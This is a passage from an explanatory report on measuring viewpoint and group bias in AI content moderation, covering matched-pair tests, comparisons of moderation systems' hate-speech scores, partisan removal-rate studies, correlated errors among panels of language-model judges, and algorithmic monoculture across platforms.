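If the model had no tendency either way, each of those 150 pairs would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, so the skew is probably real but could be very small.

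Someone has to label each post as breaking the rules or acceptable before the gap can count as under-protection or over-removal. If all the posts break the rules, the model is missing attacks on side B, whereas if all are acceptable, it is wrongly removing criticism of side A.

The p-value is also valid only if the pairs are independent. A team that makes 1,000 pairs by putting 50 names into each of 20 templates has closer to 20 independent observations, because one odd template could account for most of the 90. The net gap also understates how inconsistent the model is, because opposite differences partly cancel out. The model changed its decision on 15% of pairs, and it could be stricter about attacks on side A when the subject is immigration and about attacks on side B when the subject is guns. Real users may write about those subjects in very different proportions from the testers.

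Finally, the gap may come from the policy. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) gave eight open models the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, whose attached examples include the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. Many governments and institutions have adopted the definition, and critics object that this example restricts political speech. A model that applied the definition perfectly would flag one side of that dispute more than the other. The models also made mistakes, such as flagging news reports, quotations and neutral or critical opinions because they contained offensive or stereotypical terms.

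### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

In the largest comparison of this kind, *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Google's Perspective API, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

They built each hateful sentence from parts. It began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, such as "are ruining our country". Most sentences then added one of 70 endings, ranging from a vague "we need to act now" to a call for violence. The groups included races and religions, but also Republicans, Democrats, "anti-vaxxers" and "woke people", and some appeared under slurs as well as neutral names. With added sets of positive and neutral sentences, Fasching and Lelkes put the total at 1,336,750 sentences. (The three sets they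 list add up to 500 more.)

On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems' average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about "woke people", they ranged from 0.417 to 0.943. Much of that spread comes from differences in how strict the systems are in general. Mistral's service scored the sentences about "woke people" exactly at its average for all groups, and Perspective scored them at 0.508, almost exactly its average. But GPT-4o scored them lower than its average, at 0.464 compared with 0.569.

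Comparing two groups within each system removes the effect of that system's overall strictness. Among non-racial groups, Fasching and Lelkes describe the scores for Christians and "woke people" in the most detail.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
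| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |

All six systems gave the same hostile sentences higher scores when they were about Christians. Most definitions of hate speech cover religion and few cover political outlook, so this is not evidence of a conservative slant. Comparing Republicans with Democrats would be a fairer test. The category averages show the same distinction, at 0.737 for religion, 0.786 for race and 0.557 for ideology. The table also shows that the size of the distinction depends heavily on which system a platform buys.

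Scores also don't translate directly into flags. The four general-purpose models gave a yes-or-no answer along with each score, so Fasching and Lelkes could estimate each model's cut-off for flagging. The cut-off varied with the target. Mistral Large started flagging at around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", around 0.5 for Asians, and above 0.6 for sentences containing anti-Black slurs. Sentences about one group can therefore score lower than sentences about another and still be flagged just as often. The two moderation services each appeared to use a single cut-off for all groups, about 0.40 at OpenAI and 0.629 at Mistral, so any unevenness would come from the scores.

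The systems differed in whether they rated praise as hateful. Mistral's service gave "Alt-right members are great people" and similar sentences an average hate score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000. Both results are defensible under some policy, since some platforms ban praise of extremists. Mistral's service also gave praise of Republicans, blind people and white-collar workers average scores above 0.1, which is harder to defend.

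The study has serious limits as a measure of viewpoint bias. Few people write sentences like its test sentences, and the templates lack the irony, context and coded language that make real posts difficult to moderate. The scores also measure different things. The moderation services return their confidence that a text belongs to a prohibited category, the general-purpose models rated severity from 1 to 10, and Perspective measures toxicity, which includes plain rudeness. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its averages leave out some of the worst material.

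Fasching and Lelkes also deliberately gave the systems no definition of hate speech, because they wanted to see each system's own standard. In a preliminary test on 1,000 sentences, they tried ten prompts that varied in their definitions and level of detail, and each general-purpose model gave nearly the same answers with every prompt. That suggests the standards were stable, at least on blunt sentences, but we can't tell from it how the models would apply a long policy with exceptions. Developers have since replaced the models, so the individual scores are out of date. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are also comparing their results with people's judgements, which would help to show which systems are too strict or too lenient.

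### Identical sentences about women

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran a smaller and tighter test on models available in September 2026. They filled in 421 templates from HateCheck, a published set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, with each of seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. HateCheck labels 325 of the templates hateful and 96 acceptable, whichever group they name. The four models, all from Chinese developers, were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

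All four did well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful statements and accuracy on acceptable ones) between 0.953 and 0.966. Wang and Song then calculated an excess miss rate for each group. For each hateful template, they took the group's result and subtracted the average miss rate for the other six groups, then averaged these differences over the templates. For women, the excess was 8.3 percentage points in Hy4 and 4.4 in DeepSeek. Hy4 missed about 9% of the hateful statements about women and about 1% of those about the other groups.

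The models also explained each decision. Hy4 allowed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hostility to a group. Its explanations differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hatred of women. Such explanations may not reflect what caused the decision, but a human reviewer or a user who appeals might well see them.

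Some readers would agree with Hy4 about that sentence, because "Women like you" can mean women with your particular faults. HateCheck counts the sentence as hateful for every group, so the 8.3 points partly measure disagreement with HateCheck. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which doesn't have this ambiguity.

One remedy is to put the definition in the prompt. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, the excess miss rate for women fell to 6.7 points in Hy4 and 2.6 in DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The effect was clearer for immigrants, whom the definition does not list. Hy4's excess miss rate for them rose from 2.9 points to 6.7, and its explanations cited the omission. Even without the definition, Hy4 had passed "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as political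 commentary. The moderators who disagreed about the hostel post were divided on much the same question, so the test may have detected the model's viewpoint about political speech as well as a difference in how it treated groups.

The same method can also show that a model is less biased than its raw error rates suggest. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the acceptable statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points. Most of the original errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. GLM was still wrong to flag those statements, but its mistake was about reclaimed language, which a comparison of the raw rates alone would have missed.

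### Commercial services, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Platforms that don't want to write their own prompts can buy a ready-made moderation service. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of five such services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's Jigsaw unit, using more than five million queries.

The swap test replaced the name of a minority group with that of a dominant one, such as "gay" with "straight", and measured the change in the score. Most minority terms raised the score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ people, and "gay" alone raised scores by an average of 0.24. Terms for Latino people often lowered them. The differences were mostly larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, since a sentence that already scores near 1 has little room to rise. OpenAI's service showed the least bias. Its training may be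 one reason. OpenAI's paper, quoted by UnHerd (2022), describes training on templates such as "[subject] is selfish", with either demographic groups or random objects as the subject. A system trained this way may do better on templates than on real posts, although in this audit it also did well on sentences adapted from real posts.

Models that rely heavily on group names wrongly flag harmless statements. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, though only half were. It therefore flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

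Hartmann and colleagues also examined a sample of the services' errors by hand. Counter-speech, which quotes or confronts hatred to oppose it, made up 6% to 9% of the wrongful flags at each service. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% at OpenAI, 6% at Amazon, 4% at Microsoft and none at the other two. These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show how likely a service is to flag a counter-speech post. The later HateCheck test gives such a rate for one model, MiniMax, which wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it.

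These errors matter for viewpoints because the people who confront racism, or use a slur for themselves, tend to be on one side of the argument. Critics on the other side have complained of the opposite bias. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, found that OpenAI's moderation system flagged negative comments about some groups but allowed the same comments about others, and that it mostly favoured groups the left sees as disadvantaged. Both complaints could have the same cause. A system that raises its score whenever a post contains the word "gay" will catch more attacks on gay people than on straight people, but will also remove more harmless posts by gay people about their own lives.

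### Political posts

Political parties were an exception to Rozado's general pattern. His report, as quoted by TechStory, found that the system was more permissive of negative comments about Republicans and conservatives than about Democrats and liberals. That test is more than three years old, and few newer tests measure actual flags on political posts.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measured how often three models wrongly flagged acceptable texts when a prefix signalling a topic was added. Out of 10,000 acceptable texts, GPT-3.5 flagged about 116 more with a Republican prefix and about 38 more with a Democratic one. The figures were 106 and 18 for Llama 3.1, and 16 and zero for GPT-4. These effects are small and ambiguous, because a model that flags more texts linked to Republicans might be biased against Republican speakers or too quick to flag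 criticism of Republicans.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) varied the politician rather than the party. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, they put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences and asked seven models how favourable each sentence was to the person named. The models leaned positive for politicians on the left and negative for those on the far right, and larger models showed stronger biases. But judging sentiment is a different task from applying a moderation rule, so a model that misjudges the tone of a sentence about a far-right politician might not remove it.

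Users sometimes come across a matched pair by accident. In March 2026, ChatGPT warned that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising site, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning about ActBlue, its Democratic equivalent. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. One pair of websites isn't enough to distinguish a glitch from a wider tendency. A routine test with many pairs might have caught the problem before users did.

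### From training text to flags

Feng, Park and colleagues showed experimentally in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) that training on political text can change how a model detects hate speech. They made four versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, by training each further on a different source: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They filtered out content that seemed hateful before this training, then trained all four versions on the same labelled hate-speech data. Only the political text differed, so it was the likely cause of any consistent difference between the versions.

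Overall accuracy barely changed, staying between 88.3% and 88.8% on the main dataset. The breakdown by target shows slightly more.

| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

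Feng and colleagues report that the left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. The right-leaning versions tended to be better at detecting hate speech against white people and men, but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit did worst of all on hate speech against men. These differences are mostly one or two points. Training can evidently change a model's stated opinions a great deal while changing its moderation decisions very little. On a political questionnaire, training on left-leaning Reddit moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 to 10.

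Current models learn from far more text than RoBERTa did, and that text appears to lean left. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) traced 1.34% of the documents in RefinedWeb, an open training dataset, to left-leaning news outlets and 0.22% to right-leaning ones. The imbalance partly reflects the list of outlets, which had 74 on the left and 20 on the right. No one has repeated the 2023 experiment at the scale of a current model, so it is plausible but untested that this imbalance skews what such models flag. Skew can also arise much later in the process. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that assigning personas to models changed how often they flagged content.

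### Unequal removal rates

Most public arguments about bias rely on the simpler evidence that a platform removes more posts or accounts from one side. Suppose one side posts 400 links to false stories and the other posts 100. A platform that removes half of each side's links takes down 200 from the first and 50 from the second, although it treats them identically. Equal totals would not prove fairness either. If the platform removed 50 links from each side, it would be removing one in eight of the first side's links and half of the second's.

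MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a 2024 Nature paper by Mosleh, Yang and colleagues. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

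A neutral policy against misinformation could therefore have produced something like the observed gap. The paper does not claim that Twitter was neutral, and acknowledges that its analysis cannot rule out bias. To get closer to an answer, researchers would need to know which rule each suspended account broke, and compare accounts on the two sides that behaved alike.

The usual objection is that someone has to decide which news is low-quality. Reason, a libertarian magazine, expected its readers to raise this kind of objection when it covered the study. If the raters lean left, they may mark down conservative outlets, and then the study's measure of bad behaviour contains the bias it is trying to rule out. Mosleh and colleagues anticipated this, so they had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the 60 news sites, in addition to eight professional fact-checkers. With the balanced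 groups' ratings, the difference in sharing was still about fourfold.

Using balanced raters addresses the objection that liberal experts drove the result, but the raters still judged whole sites, so an accurate story from a distrusted site counted against the user who shared it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided this problem by looking at individual posts. They used Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users attach corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 13,658 notes on Republicans' posts met this standard, compared with 5,911 on Democrats' posts, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Republicans did not post more than Democrats in a random sample from the site.

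Someone must first choose which posts to challenge, and that choice could be partisan. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found party differences among the statements that two American fact-checking organisations checked. These could reflect what politicians' supporters say or what the fact-checkers choose to check. Renault and colleagues partly address this concern for Community Notes, where a note needs cross-party agreement to succeed. If Democrats had been proposing weak notes against Republicans, notes on Republicans' posts should have failed more often. Instead, 10.4% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts succeeded, compared with 6.8% on Democrats' posts.

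This makes it hard to attribute the whole difference in misinformation to biased raters, at least for the United States in those years. It doesn't settle whether a platform should punish misinformation, which is a dispute about the policy. It also doesn't bear directly on hate speech, for which there are no such cross-party ratings. For posts like the one about the hostel, a platform could have a politically balanced group rate a random sample under its written rule, without telling them who wrote each post or what the model decided. Among posts that received the same rating, the platform could then compare how often the model removes those from each side.

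## Checking whether several models judge independently

If one model treats viewpoints unevenly, a platform can have several models judge each post and take a vote. The vote improves on its members only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that five models each judge 80% of posts correctly. If their mistakes are independent, so that one model's mistake on a post makes the others no more likely to be wrong about it, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

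$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5\approx 0.942$$

Five identical models always give the same answer, so their majority is right 80% of the time, just like any one of them.

Majority voting can also lower accuracy on posts that most models misjudge. If each of five independent models has only a 40% chance of judging a reclaimed slur correctly, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

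### The effective number of judges

Real panels fall between independent and identical. The usual measure is r, the correlation between two judges' votes, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 for independent judges and 1 for identical ones. Researchers often correlate the judges' errors instead, because two accurate judges will vote alike whenever both are right. If two judges are each wrong about 200 of 1,000 posts, they would both be wrong on about 40 if their errors were independent, and on about 136 if r were 0.6.

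The effective number of judges is then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The average of n independent votes has one nth of the variance of a single vote. A correlation of r between the votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by this factor therefore gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. For five judges with an r of 0.6, the result is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/r, so a panel with an r of 0.6 is never equivalent to more than about 1.7 independent judges.

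The effective number of judges is not enough to calculate the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how the judges' mistakes overlap. In one simple case, the five judges all give the same shared answer on 60% of posts and judge the other 40% independently. Their correlation is 0.6, and their majority is right 85.7% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind could raise that to at most 88%.

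Panels of language models tend to be equivalent to only a few independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, used 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new prompt added much less than a new family did. *RoPoLL* (2026) pooled 13 judges and found an average correlation of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. At those correlations, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third.

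It is less clear whether such a panel outperforms its best member. The *SynthAVE* panel still beat each of its members, but in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform the best one on any dataset. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because an equally weighted vote also lets weaker models overrule the best one.

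When models' errors are correlated, the most accurate models do not always make the best panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the example of a question that a mixed panel with an average accuracy of 72% answered correctly. A panel averaging 81% got it wrong because nearly all its GPT models made the same error. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) applies the same reasoning to moderation, describing a system for detecting harmful German posts that relies on voters with uncorrelated mistakes.

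### Wrong in the same way

The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which examined over 350 models. The study used two public leaderboards based on multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349, and measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
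|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

When two models both missed a question, every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM gave the same wrong answer more often than if they had picked at random among the wrong options. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

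Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, agreement rose by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of accuracy in either model, but by only about 2 points if the models had the same developer. On Hugging Face, a shared developer or base architecture mattered more than accuracy. A panel made up of the best model from each leading company may therefore be less independent than a platform would expect from models made by different companies.

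Shared errors also weaken checks by other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. None of their tests concerned moderation. The leaderboard questions have agreed answers, and the third dataset contained models' ratings of how well CVs matched job descriptions.

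### How much agreement is too much

Whether 60% is excessive depends on what independent models would do, and the chance figure of 33% assumes that they would be equally likely to choose any wrong answer. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much such assumptions affect the result.

A simple baseline doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance of being right on the rest, they should match on 76%. Their average accuracy is still 80%, and they still judge independently. An analyst who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra 8 percentage points for monoculture.

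Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that included an estimate of each question's difficulty. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. However, the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers, so they can mask correlation within a group of similar models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost uncorrelated, because any question they all missed counted as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as the analysis added other developers' models, which got some of those questions right.

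For HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the test to detect dependence. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists there. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They advise choosing the models, questions and baselines for stated reasons, trying several reasonable baselines, and investigating if the results differ.

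A platform needs different baselines for different decisions. It should use the raw correlation between the models' errors to predict how well a vote will work, since the vote fails whether the models share a flaw or the posts are hard. It needs to separate these two causes when deciding whether another model would help. A model from another developer might catch a post that only one developer's models miss, but another similar model is unlikely to catch a post that every available model misses.

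The platform can measure how independently the models judge by giving every candidate the same policy prompt and the same labelled posts, then calculating the correlation between their errors. It should do this separately for wrongful flags and missed violations, and for each important kind of post, because models that seem fairly independent overall could still misjudge the same posts in one dialect.

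### A speaker blocked on every platform

Shared errors can also affect people across platforms that each use only one model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled this problem with two firms that take turns hiring from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one available to both. The paper proves that both firms may rationally choose the shared ranking and yet hire worse people overall than if each had used its own. When the firms use separate rankings, the second hire benefits from a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

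That result depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it does not transfer directly to moderation, where several platforms can carry the same post. Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention a more familiar worry that does apply to moderation. If everyone uses the same algorithm, a person it misjudges has nowhere else to go.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this. They divide the share of people who fail everywhere by the share that the separate failure rates would predict if failures were independent:

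$$H=\frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails})\times\cdots\times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

Suppose three platforms each wrongly remove 2% of acceptable posts. If their mistakes are independent, all three will remove the same 8 of every million acceptable posts on average. If they use the same model with the same prompt and threshold, all three will remove the same 20,000, so H is 20,000/8 = 2,500. Each platform's error rate is 2% in both cases, so no platform would notice the difference by checking only its own decisions.

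In experiments on standard fairness datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Training only a small final layer on top of the shared model made failures more uniform than adjusting the whole model did. Two platforms with the same foundation model might therefore make rather different mistakes if each adjusted the whole model.

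Real hiring data show a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined applicants assessed by models from pymetrics, a company that sells hiring assessments. People who applied for several jobs were considerably more likely to get the same result every time than they would have been if the decisions were independent.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have received none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. Using different models helped a great deal, but their rankings were still far from independent. Some of the rejected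 applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that exclusion is a good reason to object to monoculture in hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether firms use one algorithm or many. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a whole job market, applicants even fared better under a shared model, because those it ranked highly received several offers and could choose between them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people if each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but they consider that unrealistic because using more algorithms would then create more jobs.

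Moderation does use thresholds. A platform has no fixed number of places for posts, so it can leave up every post that its model scores below the cut-off. The objection that Hedden and Raghavan reject for hiring therefore applies here. If one model misreads a speaker's reclaimed slur, every platform that uses that model could block the speaker. If the platforms used different models, the post would have a real chance of staying up somewhere. An insult worded to get past one model would also get past it on every platform that uses it. How often these errors recur across platforms also depends on how much the platforms' rules and thresholds differ.

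### What retraining can fix

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with a single dataset can train several classifiers that rarely all fail on the same input, and their answer depends on why the classifiers fail.

If posts in a certain dialect make up 0.1% of all posts, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and every classifier trained on that sample may misjudge the dialect in the same way. With 5,000 posts, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that for some problems, whatever the learning method, reducing the chance of a shared failure to γ requires multiplying the amount of data by a factor that grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

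At other times the cause is chance within the training process, such as the order in which the classifier sees the examples. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can then help. The proof requires a "replicable" learning method. If the developer fixes the random choices and trains on two different samples, the two classifiers must give the same prediction for a post with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the chance that a single training run misjudges the post, and suppose that it is below one half. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

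$$P(\text{all } k \text{ runs are wrong})\le(2q+\sqrt{\rho})^k$$

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five runs, the limit is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But replicable methods need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer with enough data for k separate training sets will usually do better to train one classifier on each, which lowers the chance of a shared failure to qᵏ.

These results concern yes-or-no classifiers trained on a dataset. Cohen and colleagues leave systems built on a shared pretrained model largely to future work. A platform that sends the same post to one language model five times is not retraining it, so the guarantee does not apply. Repeating the question can average out random variation in the answers, but it cannot teach the model a dialect it never learned.

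### Shared blind spots and conflicting verdicts

Fasching and Lelkes found large differences in how moderation systems scored the same hateful sentences, even though models share many errors. Both can be true partly because models can apply different thresholds and still make the same mistakes. Suppose two models give every post the same score, but one flags posts above 0.4 and the other flags those above 0.7. They disagree about every post that scores between the two thresholds. But if both give a coded insult 0.1 and a harmless reclaimed slur 0.9, both miss the insult and wrongly flag the slur.

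If five models rank all posts in the same order and differ only in their thresholds, the majority decision always matches that of the model with the middle threshold. A vote among them adds very little, because the platform could get the same result from one model by adjusting its threshold. Real models do not rank posts identically, but frequent disagreement does not by itself show that a panel has several perspectives.

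Errors are clearly defined on a multiple-choice test, but in moderation what counts as an error can depend on the annotators. Changing the annotators can therefore change both each model's error rate and the correlation between two models' errors. On contested posts, a platform should calculate the correlation against several groups' labels, or report how often the models agree and which groups agree with them.

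Models can also disagree because of randomness in training. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the classifier's starting values and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. At least two of these versions disagreed on 34% of the texts across four datasets. For a second classifier, with 16 versions kept, the figure was 24%.

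The 34% figure counts every text on which at least one of the 35 versions differed from the rest, so it can only rise as researchers add versions. Any two versions disagreed on only 8.3% of texts on average. Gomez and colleagues used small RoBERTa models and deliberately difficult datasets, so current language models may well have lower rates of disagreement. But difficult posts cannot account for all of the conflict, because the versions sometimes gave conflicting results even on texts where all the human annotators had agreed.

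These versions had the same training data and design, so their conflicts do not represent different viewpoints. Gomez and colleagues compare the versions to judges who flip coins, and argue that a restriction on speech should follow from a rule. In the first set of classifiers, conflicting decisions were also more common for anti-LGBTQ texts (about 35%) than for texts attacking women or men (about 30%). A majority vote over many retrained versions would make the outcome depend less on one random seed, but it would keep any bias that all the versions learned from their data.

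### One standard or many

Using a single model has advantages. If a platform applies the same model, prompt and threshold to everyone, two users who post the same words in the same context should get the same result, and users can learn what to expect. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and correct, because outcomes follow directly from its rankings. In moderation, testers using matched pairs would have one system to check instead of a dozen.

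A platform can use several models and still treat its users equally if it sends every post to the same panel and combines the votes by the same rule. Assigning each post to a randomly chosen model would be unfair, since a user's right to speak would then depend on chance. Some variation between platforms is easier to defend because it gives a wrongly blocked speaker another chance. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) makes a similar distinction, recommending controlled variation between models where uniform outcomes are a greater worry than arbitrary ones.

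Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one that everybody shares. In their hiring simulations, a shared average of many independent estimates selected better candidates than separate algorithms did, and both did better than one ordinary algorithm. But the simulated estimates had independent errors, whereas language models' errors are correlated. Also, if every platform shared one panel of models, a speaker the panel wrongly blocked would be blocked everywhere.

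Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it can stop people from learning. In another simulation, people who shared all their information and always chose what looked best were more likely to settle on the wrong option than people in separate groups. Something similar could happen in moderation. If every platform removes a certain kind of post, nobody finds out whether leaving it up would have done harm.

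*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), from the European civil society law organisation ECNL, warns that a small number of foundation models already set the norms for speech online. Most platforms adapt such a model instead of building their own, so a developer's choices in training can spread to every platform that uses its model. This is plausible, since Llama Guard 4, for example, seemed to keep some of Meta's standards even when researchers gave it Bluesky's rules. How far these choices spread is uncertain, because the method of adaptation can make a large difference, as Bommasani and colleagues found, and few platforms disclose which models they use.

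Foundation models seem to share some default values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which answers they preferred to everyday chatbot requests, and gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a single model wrote four answers to a request in the ordinary way, an average of 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised that to 60%. Answers produced this way by one model worked much better than ordinary answers from all 21 for teaching models a range of human preferences.

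Changing one model's instructions may therefore widen the range of values more than adding models does. The reverse may be true for mistakes, since using a new model family made the judges in the *SynthAVE* panel more independent than using a new prompt did. A platform that wants its judges to differ in both their values and their mistakes will probably have to vary both the prompts and the models.

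## Creating different perspectives with prompts, personas and separately trained models

A platform can create different perspectives on a post in four ways. It can tell one model to stress different considerations, such as harm or free expression, or to judge posts as different people would. It can train separate models on text from different communities, or it can use models from different developers.

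| Method | What varies | What stays shared | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that stress one consideration | The weight given to harm, expression or law | The base model and its blind spots | One more judgement per post for each prompt |
| Personas | The person the model imitates | The base model, including its stereotypes | One more judgement per post for each persona, and checks against real people |
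| Community-tuned models | The text or labels used in the last stage of training | Usually the starting model | Collecting the text or labels, then training and running each model |
| Models from different developers | Training data, tuning and default standards | Many of the same errors | Several suppliers, and new tests whenever one of them updates its model |

### Prompts that stress one consideration

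*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) describes a panel of five agents that share one base model, with prompts that stress harm, context, community norms, free expression and law. For the hostel post, a prompt about harm would direct the model to the effect on the people living there, while one about expression would direct it to what would be lost by removing a demand about asylum policy.

Giving each agent a different prompt is the easiest method to set up, since someone only has to write a few paragraphs. The platform can publish the prompts without claiming that they represent what any group of people thinks. Each agent has to read the rules and the post separately, so running five agents costs roughly five times as much as running one.

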